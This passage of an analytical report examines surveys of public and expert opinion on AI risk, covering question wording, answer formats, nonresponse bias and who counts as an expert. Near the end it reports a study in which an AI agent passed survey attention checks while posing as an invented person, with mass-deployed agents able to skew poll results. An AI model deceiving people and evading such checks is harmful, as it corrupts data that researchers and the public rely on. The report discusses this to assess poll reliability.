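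Funders might want to use such results to divide money between kinds of work. In a comment on the survey, Maxime Riche calculated that work on cooperation would be only half as valuable as work on the hardest alignment problems, judging by the importance of the problems alone. Clarke doubted that the answers could support this conclusion, because the respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and one kind of work can reduce several risks. For instance, better cooperation between countries could make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. Riche replied that uncertain estimates are still worth using if nobody has better ones, and that the uncertainty may be a reason to spread money across several approaches.

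### Does knowing more about AI safety make people more worried?

Specialists might be worried because they know more about the risks, or they might have become specialists because they were worried. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind differences in concern. P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Most were university researchers, and only a few specialized in AI safety.

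The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1, "strongly disagree", to 5, "strongly agree". The table shows five of the statements and each group's average rating.

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
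| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Field concludes that experts are split between two worldviews. Those who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. They also generally want more advanced AI sooner. Those who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to expect AI systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and they want researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks.

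The evidence for two distinct camps is not strong. Field shows that certain beliefs tend to go together, but they would also do so if experts were spread evenly between the two extremes. The average ratings for the three "tool" statements are close to the middle of the scale. At least 20% of respondents must have agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them (77 + 43 − 100).

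The groups differ least about whether AI systems will develop a drive for self-preservation and control, and by far the most about whether people can simply turn AI systems off and whether the risks are overstated. They may therefore disagree more about whether people can control AI than about what drives it will develop. But the averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh (1.57 is 11 divided by 7), which suggests that only seven of them answered this part.

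Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence and scalable oversight. Instrumental convergence is the theory that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Only 21% knew it fairly well or well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

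This leads Field to suggest that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was a modest −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, since people who find the risks implausible have little reason to read about them.

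An experiment in the same survey gives some evidence against Field's explanation. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. The warnings had no clear effect on respondents' opinions. But having people read for less than five minutes is a weak test, and the sample was too small to detect a slight change.

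Field's statements are mostly about AI systems getting out of control, so a respondent who thinks those fears are overstated may still have other fears about AI. When Field asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one person answered that the most pressing danger was not evil AI but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

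## How much do the wording and format of a question change the answer?

Wording and format can make the same fear look rare or widespread. In US polls on AI and human extinction since 2023, the headline figure has ranged from 4% to 73%, depending on what pollsters asked and which answers they added together. Rankings of fears vary less, but a pollster can still reverse a ranking by dividing up the list of fears differently.

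### Two polls about human survival

In September 2026, 73% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. In October, 33% told ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos that the growth of AI brought a high risk of human extinction. So many people are unlikely to have changed their minds within weeks, so most of the 40-point gap probably comes from differences between the questions.

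The biggest difference is the cut-off. Quinnipiac's 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned, while the 33% includes only people who called the risk high. Comparing only the strongest answers, 38% and 33%, reduces the gap to 5 points. The Pulse of NH gives a margin of error of 2 points for the October poll, and Quinnipiac's March AI poll had one of 3.3 points. The margin on the difference between two such polls is about 4 points, so chance could explain much of the remaining gap.

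The two figures still measure different things. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of extinction may be very concerned, because so much is at stake, without calling the risk high. "Could potentially threaten" is also easier to agree with than "extinction", since it covers a threat that people manage to defeat. Both differences should raise Quinnipiac's figure. However, neither poll's answers correspond to a fixed probability. Few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, so a respondent could reasonably call a 5% chance of extinction "high".

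In mid-September, Politico and the research firm Public First used another scale to ask 2,064 US adults online about the risk that AI will destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Depending on which answers they counted, a journalist could accurately report that 17%, 37% or 63% of Americans fear extinction. The Blaze wrote that more than half believe AI could wipe out humanity, and Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* also gave the 63% figure first.

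The polls agree more closely when only strong answers are counted. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of registered voters said in early summer that extinction from AI was likely. The other strong answers came from the 38% who were very concerned, the 33% who saw a high risk and the 37% who saw at least a significant one. Roughly a quarter to two-fifths of Americans seem to give a strong answer when asked about AI and extinction.

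### Neutral answers

A neutral option can reduce the share of people who choose either side. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In April, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported that 30% of registered voters thought AI hurt their personal lives, 26% thought it helped and 43% said it made no difference. In the October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, nearly everyone took a side: 49% called AI bad for them personally and 50% called it good.

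Among the Fox News respondents who took a side, about 54% (30 out of 56) said AI hurt them. That is close to Quinnipiac's and ABC's figures, so the lower overall share in the Fox News poll doesn't show that its respondents liked AI more. Many people probably don't notice much effect from AI and choose a side only if they have to. Quinnipiac also asked about the future, which gives people more to fear than a question about their lives today.

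### Changing a few words

Researchers can isolate the effect of wording with a split-sample experiment, in which randomly chosen parts of one sample get different versions of a question. Any difference in answers too large to be chance must come from the question. Comparing two polls can't isolate this effect, because the polls also differ in date and sample.

AI Impacts varied the wording of its question about extinction in its surveys of AI researchers, including the 2023 survey. Everyone who saw a version of the question estimated the probability of human extinction or severe disempowerment, but the versions named different causes or time limits.

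| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. The median estimate for the question about control should therefore have been no higher than the median for the general question, but it was twice as high.

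The standard error of the difference between the two means is

SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂) = √(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) ≈ 1.2

where s is the standard deviation of each group's answers and n is its size. This gives a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 3.2 points. Grace and colleagues also report the same pattern for 2022, with medians of 5% and 10%.

A likely explanation is that mentioning control helps respondents imagine how a catastrophe would happen. People often judge a detailed story to be more probable than the broader event that includes it, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Subtracting the estimate for loss of control (19.4%) from the estimate for all causes (16.2%) therefore doesn't give researchers' estimate for misuse and other causes, as the result would be minus 3.2 percentage points.

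The medians make the effect look larger than it is, though. About 47% of researchers answered 10% or more to the general question, compared with 51% for the question about control. This small difference moves the median because one share is just under half and the other is just over.

The mean was 1.8 points lower with the 100-year limit, but this difference could be due to chance. When AI Impacts asked researchers how much society should prioritize AI safety research, it gave some of them an extra example of such research, work on biased AI models. The two groups gave almost identical answers. The extra example probably changed few people's idea of safety research, whereas the mention of control brought a specific disaster to mind.

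Wording had a much larger effect on researchers' forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation*, they gave the same chance by 2116. The 69-year gap is odd, since an occupation consists largely of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for it, and suggest that some respondents may have considered physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks.

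AI Impacts also gave half its respondents fixed years and asked how likely machines were to reach a milestone by then. It gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked how many years it would take for the milestone to become that likely. The fixed-years group put a 50% chance of machines that can do every task 34 years away, while the fixed-probabilities group put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, splits its forecasting questions the same way. The format could also affect concern, because someone who expects powerful AI in 17 years has more reason to worry about the next two decades than someone who expects it in 34.

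The way a survey describes AI may also affect the answers. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. About two months later, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, found that 48% expected more good than harm. It suspects Monmouth's description may have made people picture hostile machines. But the two polls also offered different answer options and used different samples, so the description may account for only part of the gap.

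*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) is better suited to testing this because it varies how human-like the language is in briefing packets about AI. Its questions cover loss of human control, lost jobs and who is responsible for harm. Reading about AI beforehand doesn't always change people's answers, since the short warnings in Field's experiment had no clear effect.

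### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in the 2023 study of college graduates that Grace and colleagues cite. It asked 912 graduates for the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100 from any cause, and their median answer in percentages was 5%, or 1 in 20. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample answered in odds after seeing examples of rare events, and the median fell to 1 in 15 million.

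The second estimate of the chance of extinction, 1 in 15 million, is 750,000 times smaller than the first, 5%. In a world of about 8 billion people, the first amounts to 400 million expected deaths and the second to about 530. Estimates for extinction caused by AI differed by nearly as large a factor.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. Commenters disagreed about this under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's post about the results. One expected the examples to have the larger effect, because several tiny probabilities would pull people's answers down. Another thought the format would matter even with few examples, because people are used to seeing odds for things like lotteries and percentages for things like elections.

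Research on how people read probabilities gives some support to the first view. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "1 in 20" more alarming than "5%". If this applied when people write down their own estimates, switching to odds should have made them more cautious about entering a high risk, but it would hardly have lowered their estimates by a factor of 750,000. But reading a number is a different task from producing one, so the commenters' question remains open.

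The lower estimate isn't necessarily closer to what people believe. Someone who has just read the odds of being killed by lightning may feel that extinction must be rarer and give a much lower number. Most people have probably never put a number on extinction, so they rely on whatever reference points the survey gives them. Such results are weak evidence for any particular public estimate of p(doom), but they may still show which dangers people consider more likely.

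A survey could reduce the problem by showing both formats together, for instance by explaining that 0.1% means 1 in 1,000. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends using several formats when presenting risks to the public.

### Rating AI alone or choosing from a list

Fear of AI appears much stronger when people rate it on its own than when they compare it with other dangers. Rethink Priorities asked the same 2,444 US adults several questions in April 2023, so differences between samples can't explain the gaps.

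| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How much do you worry in daily life about AI's negative effects? | A fair amount or more | 28% |
| How likely is AI to cause extinction within 50 years? | At least moderately likely | 22% |
| How likely is AI to cause extinction within 10 years? | At least moderately likely | 9% |
| Which of these is most likely to cause extinction? | AI | 4% |

Nuclear war was the most common answer to the last question, at 42%. A respondent could consider extinction from AI moderately likely and still think nuclear war more likely, so the 22% who take the danger from AI seriously are compatible with the 4% who put it above all the others. The poll took place five months after ChatGPT came out, so the table is now mainly of historical interest.

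An earlier YouGov poll found that 46% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, but it left unclear what "concerned" meant. Rethink Priorities therefore asked about worry and likelihood separately. In its survey, 72% of Americans said they worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives.

The time limit seems to matter as well. In YouGov's poll, which set no deadline, 44% called extinction from AI very or somewhat likely, twice the share in Rethink Priorities' poll, which set a 50-year limit. But Rethink Priorities also offered "slightly likely" as an answer, and some people who chose it might have told YouGov "somewhat likely".

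In 2026, Jain found a similar gap between rating a danger and giving it priority. Of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Since 25% of voters thought extinction was likely and did not list AI, only about 2% did both. That means about 7% of those who thought extinction was likely listed AI, compared with between 5% and 6% of all other voters. Rounding affects numbers this small, but voters who think extinction is likely seem barely more inclined than others to list AI as a top issue.

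These voters may care more about rent or healthcare this year than about a disaster they can't prevent. Or they may have called extinction likely without much thought. Rethink Priorities warns that surveys on such an unfamiliar subject can record "pseudo-opinions", which people form only because someone asked.

Lists also remind people of dangers they would not otherwise have mentioned. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. About 9% mentioned AI. In a 2023 YouGov poll that let people choose up to three causes from a list, 17% chose AI or robots.

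Climate change had a lower share on YouGov's list (38%) than when people wrote their own answers (58%), partly because people wrote down three causes but ticked only about two. AI's share was higher on the list even though people ticked fewer causes, which strengthens the evidence that the prompt had an effect. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until they see it, or may fear looking silly if they bring it up.

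In its 2023 poll, respondents guessed, on average, that 18% of Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely, but only 9% said they thought so themselves. Some may have been too embarrassed to admit their own fear, or respondents may have overestimated how worried others were.

### Splitting and merging categories

When researchers sort answers into categories, the ranking can depend on how broad each category is. In Rethink Priorities' British survey, climate change came first at 58%, ahead of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction at 42%. Rethink Priorities then merged these weapons with war in general, and climate change with pollution and other environmental problems. War now came first at 75% and the environment second at 65%, although the answers were the same. Many people had written "war" without mentioning nuclear weapons, so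 the narrower categories separated their answers from those about nuclear weapons.

The UCL survey of AI researchers has a similar problem, because it counted malicious use (10.6%) and misuse (9.9%) separately. Malicious use alone was about three times as common as existential risk, which was a single category (3.4%). If no researcher mentioned both malicious use and misuse, merging them would give 20.5%, about six times the figure for existential risk.

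But UCL could equally have divided malicious use into cyberattacks, weapons, fraud and surveillance. If the answers had split evenly among those four categories, each would have scored 2.65%, and existential risk would have ranked above all of them. The next table shows how the choice of categories affects a comparison between misuse and misalignment. For misalignment, the table uses UCL's categories on alignment and control (4.0%), existential risk (3.4%) and disempowerment (1.0%).

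| How an analyst could group the answers | Largest misuse category | Largest misalignment category |
|---|---|---|
| As UCL published them | 10.6% | 4.0% |
| Misuse merged, misalignment split | Up to 20.5% | 4.0% |
| Misuse split into eight equal parts by topic, misalignment merged | Up to 2.6% | Up to 8.4% |

The merged figures are upper limits because the categories can overlap. Even if the misalignment categories overlapped completely, the merged category would still lead the last row with 4.0%. The table shows that "the most common worry" means little unless the categories are about equally broad, but it doesn't suggest that researchers fear misalignment more. Merging both sides is fairer, and misuse then leads by at least 10.6% to 8.4%, provided that everything under "malicious use" counts as misuse.

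Rating questions have the same weakness if an analyst combines the results by category. Suppose a survey lists five kinds of misuse and one kind of misalignment, and 30% of respondents are very worried about each. If the answers were independent, 83% of respondents (1 − 0.7⁵) would be very worried about at least one kind of misuse, compared with 30% for misalignment. In practice, people who worry about one danger also tend to worry about others, so the gap would be smaller, but it would disappear only if the same 30% were very worried about every kind of misuse.

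A long list can also favour misalignment if it divides misalignment into several scenarios. In the 2020 survey of specialists on existential catastrophe, three of the five scenarios involved misaligned systems, and misalignment ranked first only when those three were combined. If the survey had listed three kinds of misuse and one broad misalignment scenario, misuse might have ranked first.

### The order of questions

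Earlier questions can influence answers to later ones by bringing particular ideas to mind. This may help explain why AI researchers expected automating every occupation to take so much longer than automating every task. Before asking about all occupations, AI Impacts asked respondents to forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. The most common type of answer, with 91 responses, was computer and mathematical work, which includes the respondents' own field.

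Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for automating all jobs. Researchers asked about tasks did not go through these steps, but they were also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The effect of the order therefore can't be separated from the effects of the other differences.

Pollsters often rotate questions or answers so that their order doesn't favour one side. In a February 2026 poll about nuclear weapons, AP-NORC (2026) gave half of its respondents the answer options in reverse order. This spreads the advantage of coming first over both ends of the scale, though respondents may still favour the option they see first. Rotation would also suit lists of AI risks, where extinction may seem more remote to someone who has just rated hacking and job losses. Fox News states in the notes to its AI poll that question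 wording and order can influence results.

### Agreement bias

Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, especially if they have no firm opinion. This matters for AI because many widely quoted survey items consist of a single alarming statement. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 US adults, 58% said they feared that "AI could risk the future of humankind", while 20% disagreed, according to GovTech's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?*. Even more, 67%, feared that AI would have "uncontrollable consequences".

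If one in ten respondents would have agreed with any statement, 10 points of the 58% would reflect that tendency rather than views about AI. Among the remaining 90% of respondents, 48 out of 90, or about 53%, would have agreed, so a narrow majority would still fear for humanity's future. A pollster could measure the actual size of the bias by giving half the sample the opposite statement, that AI poses no risk to the future of humankind.

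Agreement with contrasting statements doesn't prove bias. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), 69.5% of US adults agreed that AI would have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least 21% agreed with both. Agreeing with both is reasonable, because a technology can help doctors and also put people out of work, though some respondents may have agreed out of habit.

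Agreement bias distorts trends less than it distorts individual results. i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity's future at risk* reports that in May 2023, 61% of respondents in a similar Reuters/Ipsos poll thought AI could threaten humanity's future and 22% disagreed. That balance hardly changed over the next two years, even though AI advanced rapidly. If roughly the same share of people agree out of habit each time, the bias raises both results but has little effect on the change between them.

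### Two questions in one

Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development". This asks about both the standards and the delay they might cause. Supporters may accept a delay to get the standards, or they may welcome it. Among the 9% who were opposed, some may object to outside regulation and others only to slower progress. The clause probably makes the 86% stronger evidence of support for standards, because the prospect of delay could put people off. But the result doesn't show how many people want AI to slow down.

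A well-known statement by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, combines even more claims: that AI could cause extinction, that preventing this should be a global priority, and that the danger belongs in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used it as an agree-or-disagree question for the audience of a talk at Harvard University. A person has to believe all three claims to agree without reservation, so someone who accepts the danger but considers nuclear war far more urgent has no clear answer.

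The Harvard survey also asked for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, in nearly the same words as AI Impacts, and then asked how confident people were in their number. The options ran from "pure guess" to a firm view that nothing would change. Analysts can then check whether the people who call their answer a guess are the ones who write 5%.

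## Who answers these surveys, and how much does that bias the results?

Between 80% and 96% of the people invited to recent expert surveys on AI did not answer. If those who answered were more worried than the rest, the surveys overstate how common worry is, an error called nonresponse bias. AI Impacts has published several checks on its surveys of AI researchers. They suggest the bias is modest, perhaps enough to make a true 30% appear as 40%, but probably not enough to account for most of the concern. The choice of whom to count as an expert can affect the results more than nonresponse does.

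### How surveyors find respondents

In 2023, AI Impacts collected the names of about 21,800 authors from six publication venues and emailed the 92% whose addresses it found. According to AI Impacts, which runs a rival survey, UCL recruited researchers in a similar way but got a response rate of only 4%. If that figure is right, UCL must have sent about 100,000 invitations.

Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists for the Delphi study in four ways. They emailed people in a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, let people put themselves forward on a public form, and approached others through professional networks. They could track invitations only for the database and the nominations, so about 40% of the panel (109 of 272) came through channels with no known response rate.

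| Survey | Invitations | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 | About 4,300 (implied) | 738 | 17% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| UCL, 2024 | About 100,000 (implied) | 4,260 | 4% |
| Delphi study, 2025, tracked channels only | 826 | 163 | 20% |

AI Impacts received 1,580 responses in 2024, a response rate of about 9% if it reached as many working addresses as in 2023.

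Pollsters recruit for a probability panel such as Pew's by drawing home addresses at random, because they have no complete list of the public's email addresses. They invite the residents to take surveys regularly. People drop out at every stage, so the response rate, counted from the first invitation, is often only a few percent. A response rate would be of little use for judging an opt-in panel such as YouGov's, because the panel doesn't start from a random sample.

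In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) think UCL's survey is the largest ever of AI researchers. A large sample reduces random error but not bias. With 4,260 randomly chosen respondents, the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points, but nonresponse bias could shift the results by ten times as much.

A low response rate leaves more room for bias, though it doesn't prove that a survey is biased. Suppose 40% of respondents are worried. With a response rate of 15%, the share among everyone invited could be from 6%, if no nonrespondents are worried, to 91%, if all of them are. With a response rate of 70%, the range would be 28% to 58%. Grace and colleagues defend their 15% as typical. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about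 10%.

### What nonresponse does to a percentage

Suppose that a share s of the people invited are concerned about AI, and that concerned people are r times as likely to answer as the others. The share of respondents who are concerned is then

observed share = rs / (rs + 1 − s)

Suppose a survey team invites 1,100 researchers, of whom 200 (18%) are concerned and 900 are not. If 30% of the concerned researchers and 10% of the others answer, the team will hear from 60 concerned researchers and 90 others. It would report that 40% of respondents are concerned, more than twice the true share.

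To work backwards from an observed share o, an analyst can rearrange the formula:

true share = o / (o + r(1 − o))

| How likely concerned people are to answer, compared with others (r) | True share if 40% of respondents are concerned |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds as likely | 50% |
| Equally likely | 40% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 31% |
| Twice as likely | 25% |
| 3 times as likely | 18% |

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. If 40% of respondents held that view, and researchers who held it were three times as likely to answer as those who didn't, nearly one in five researchers would still hold it.

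Response bias could change the median more easily. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, which is why the median was 5%. If researchers with that view were more than about 1.4 times as likely to answer as the others (58 divided by 42), they would make up less than half of all researchers, and the true median would be below 5%.

### Are worried researchers more likely to answer?

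Nobody can measure r directly, because people who don't answer don't reveal their opinions. Surveyors can only limit how much people's opinions affect whether they answer, or look for signs of that effect afterwards.

AI Impacts tries to prevent people's views from influencing whether they take part. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", though recipients could still guess more from the team's names or from links to earlier surveys. In 2022, Katja Grace tried different combinations of logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Each combination got a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders, although she says this was not a careful experiment.

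About 15% of people who look at the first questions leave without answering any. They can see only the first three pages, and extinction first comes up on the third. About 95% of those who start answering reach the end, so few can be leaving because they object to the later questions.

Payment can also reduce bias, because it attracts people who have no strong feelings about the topic. AI Impacts offered $50 for a survey that took a median of about 16 minutes. Grace (2023) doubted that the money had much effect on the 2022 response rate. But in a 2023 test, people offered money were substantially more likely to answer, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone.

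Another way to check for participation bias is to compare people who answer immediately with those who answer only after reminders. If the late group is less concerned, people who never answer may be even less concerned. AI Impacts sent at least four reminders in 2023, but its appendix on participation bias reports only other checks.

A survey team can also check for non-response bias by pressing some non-respondents to answer. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an expert survey from the early 2010s that asked when machines would match people at most jobs. One invited expert refused to respond to "such a biased questionnaire", and the surveyors worried that sceptics were staying away. They emailed 28 non-respondents personally, but only three then responded. Those three forecasts gave no sign that sceptics were missing, but they are far too few to rule it out.

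### What the people who don't answer are like

AI Impacts looked up public information about 369 people who answered its 2023 survey and 589 who did not. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to answer as the average person invited. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for people with at least 1,000 citations, and 84% for people in Asia.

Respondents to earlier surveys also tended to be less senior than non-respondents. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey had worked in the field for an average of 8.6 years, compared with 11.1 for non-respondents, and had far fewer citations. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that respondents to a 2019 survey had fewer citations than non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021) describes this academic skew as common in surveys of AI talent.

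Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation from AI Impacts because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she suggests that such surveys attract people who get less email or are keen to be heard, and so "more junior people". The citation figures are consistent with her guess that respondents are more junior, but they don't show that junior people are more worried.

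Uneven response rates bias the results only if the groups also differ in their opinions. Respondents in industry and academia both gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, so having too few people from industry probably had little effect on the results. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe and North America. Since people in Asia were less likely to answer, the survey may slightly understate researchers' concern.

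These checks cover only traits that AI Impacts could look up. A sample could match the field in age, employer and country and still contain too many worried people. AI Impacts accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably overrepresented, but argues that there are too few of them to matter much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them were among the 40% who were concerned, about 33% of the remaining respondents would still be concerned.

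Some people may also decline to take part *because* they are worried. In 2024, AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they hadn't taken part, and 12 answered. Two wanted to prevent harm they expected from such research. Their objections included that it encourages efforts to slow AI down and that it draws attention to long-term risks at the expense of present problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that expert surveys overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. These researchers may expect powerful AI soon, but we can't infer from that whether they fear it.

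Concern probably didn't triple people's chance of answering AI Impacts' surveys. Women made up about one in ten of the people invited, which means that men were about 1.6 times as likely as women to answer. If concern had as large an effect as gender, and 40% of respondents were concerned, the true share would be about 30%. The invitation didn't mention the subject, so it would be surprising if people's opinions on it had a much stronger effect than that. This argument doesn't apply to UCL's survey, which has had fewer published checks, or to the specialists who volunteered for the Delphi study.

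### Who counts as an expert?

Even if everyone answered, the results would depend on whom the survey team invited. Mitchell objects that AI Impacts left out the leading venues for research on AI ethics, so people who publish only at those venues were not invited. If they worry more about discrimination and surveillance than other researchers do, including them would raise those concerns in the ranking.

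The Delphi study's definition of an expert favors people who are concerned about AI risk, because it required experience or publications in AI risk and governance. A computer scientist who read the arguments for catastrophic risk, found them weak and returned to work on image recognition would not qualify, although her opinion is also informed. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who nominate themselves for surveys on AI risk may be more concerned than other experts.

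Familiarity with safety research can matter as much as the field someone works in. In Field's survey, people who knew about scalable oversight were much less likely than other respondents to think we can always turn AI off. A journalist could report either group's answer as the view of AI experts. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about the subject.

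The type of employer may matter too. Academia and industry had the same median in AI Impacts' survey, but "industry" included far more than the few companies that build the most advanced systems. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive AI progress than people at those companies. Views also vary by region, and 79% of the Delphi panel came from Europe or North America.

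*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of people at Harvard University who were about to hear a talk on existential risk from AI. Their mean estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among researchers who answered a similar question from AI Impacts. Self-selection probably contributed to the gap, because people who attend a talk about extinction are likely to take the risk seriously already. Differences in wording, the use of answer ranges instead of free numbers, and two years of progress in AI may also have contributed.

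### Percentages, rankings and trends

Nonresponse bias usually distorts a percentage more than a ranking. Suppose that 40% of researchers worry about misuse, a different 20% worry about misalignment, and people with either worry are twice as likely to answer as people with neither. The survey would report 50% and 25%. Both figures are too high, but misuse is still well ahead.

Bias in who answers can change which fear ranks higher if it affects one more than the other. Suppose 40% of people worry about misuse and 25% about misalignment. If people who worry about misalignment are three times as likely to answer as people who don't, and worry about misuse makes no difference, the results will show 50% worrying about misalignment. Misuse will stay at 40% as long as the two worries are unrelated, so misalignment will wrongly appear to be the more common worry.

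Critics of AI Impacts suspect that its surveys include too many respondents who fear AI systems getting out of control. Yet in the 2023 survey, false information and dangerous tools drew more extreme concern than wrongly set goals. If the critics are right, concern about misuse probably exceeds concern about misalignment by more than the survey shows. The Delphi ranking is less reliable because experts rated the severity of only those risks they claimed to know about, so the bias could differ between risks.

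Trends are reliable only if the bias stays the same from one survey to the next. Grace reports that the share of researchers who put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 50% or more rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. The 2016 survey attracted a lot of publicity. If this had made very pessimistic researchers three times as likely as others to answer the next one, a true share that stayed at 3% would have appeared as 8.5% in 2022, and nearly all of the rise would be due to who answered rather than a change in opinion. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

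### Panels of the public

Polls of the public have the same problem. If people who follow AI news are more likely to join a panel than others of the same age and education, weighting by age and education can't remove the bias. This can also happen in a probability panel, though random invitations prevent people from signing themselves up because they like taking surveys.

Opt-in panels have a further problem, because they reward people for finishing surveys and some members click through without reading. If a share c of respondents answer a yes-or-no question at random, then

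observed share = (1 − c)s + c/2

If 10% of respondents answered a yes-or-no question at random, a fear that 4% of people hold would appear to be held by 8.6%, while one that 50% hold would stay at 50%. Careless answers therefore inflate estimates of rare opinions most and narrow the gaps between common and rare ones.

False answers can bias results more than random ones, since people may say yes to everything in the hope of qualifying for more surveys. In a 2022 Pew experiment, 12% of adults under 30 in an opt-in sample claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, a licence almost nobody in the country has. If a poll from a similar panel finds that 12% of young adults hold some startling belief about AI, the result might reflect only false answers of this kind.

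Panel companies try to catch careless members with attention checks, such as an instruction to tick a particular box. But in 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that an AI agent could pass nearly all standard attention checks while giving answers consistent with an invented person's background. Someone paid per survey could run many such agents, and someone with a political aim could tell them what to answer. If 5% of a sample were agents instructed to sound alarmed about AI, and 50% of the real respondents were alarmed, the survey result would be 52.5%. It is unclear how often this happens in real polls. It is harder to do in phone interviews and in panels that invite people at random addresses, because one person can't easily sign up under many names.

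### Sponsors with a policy aim

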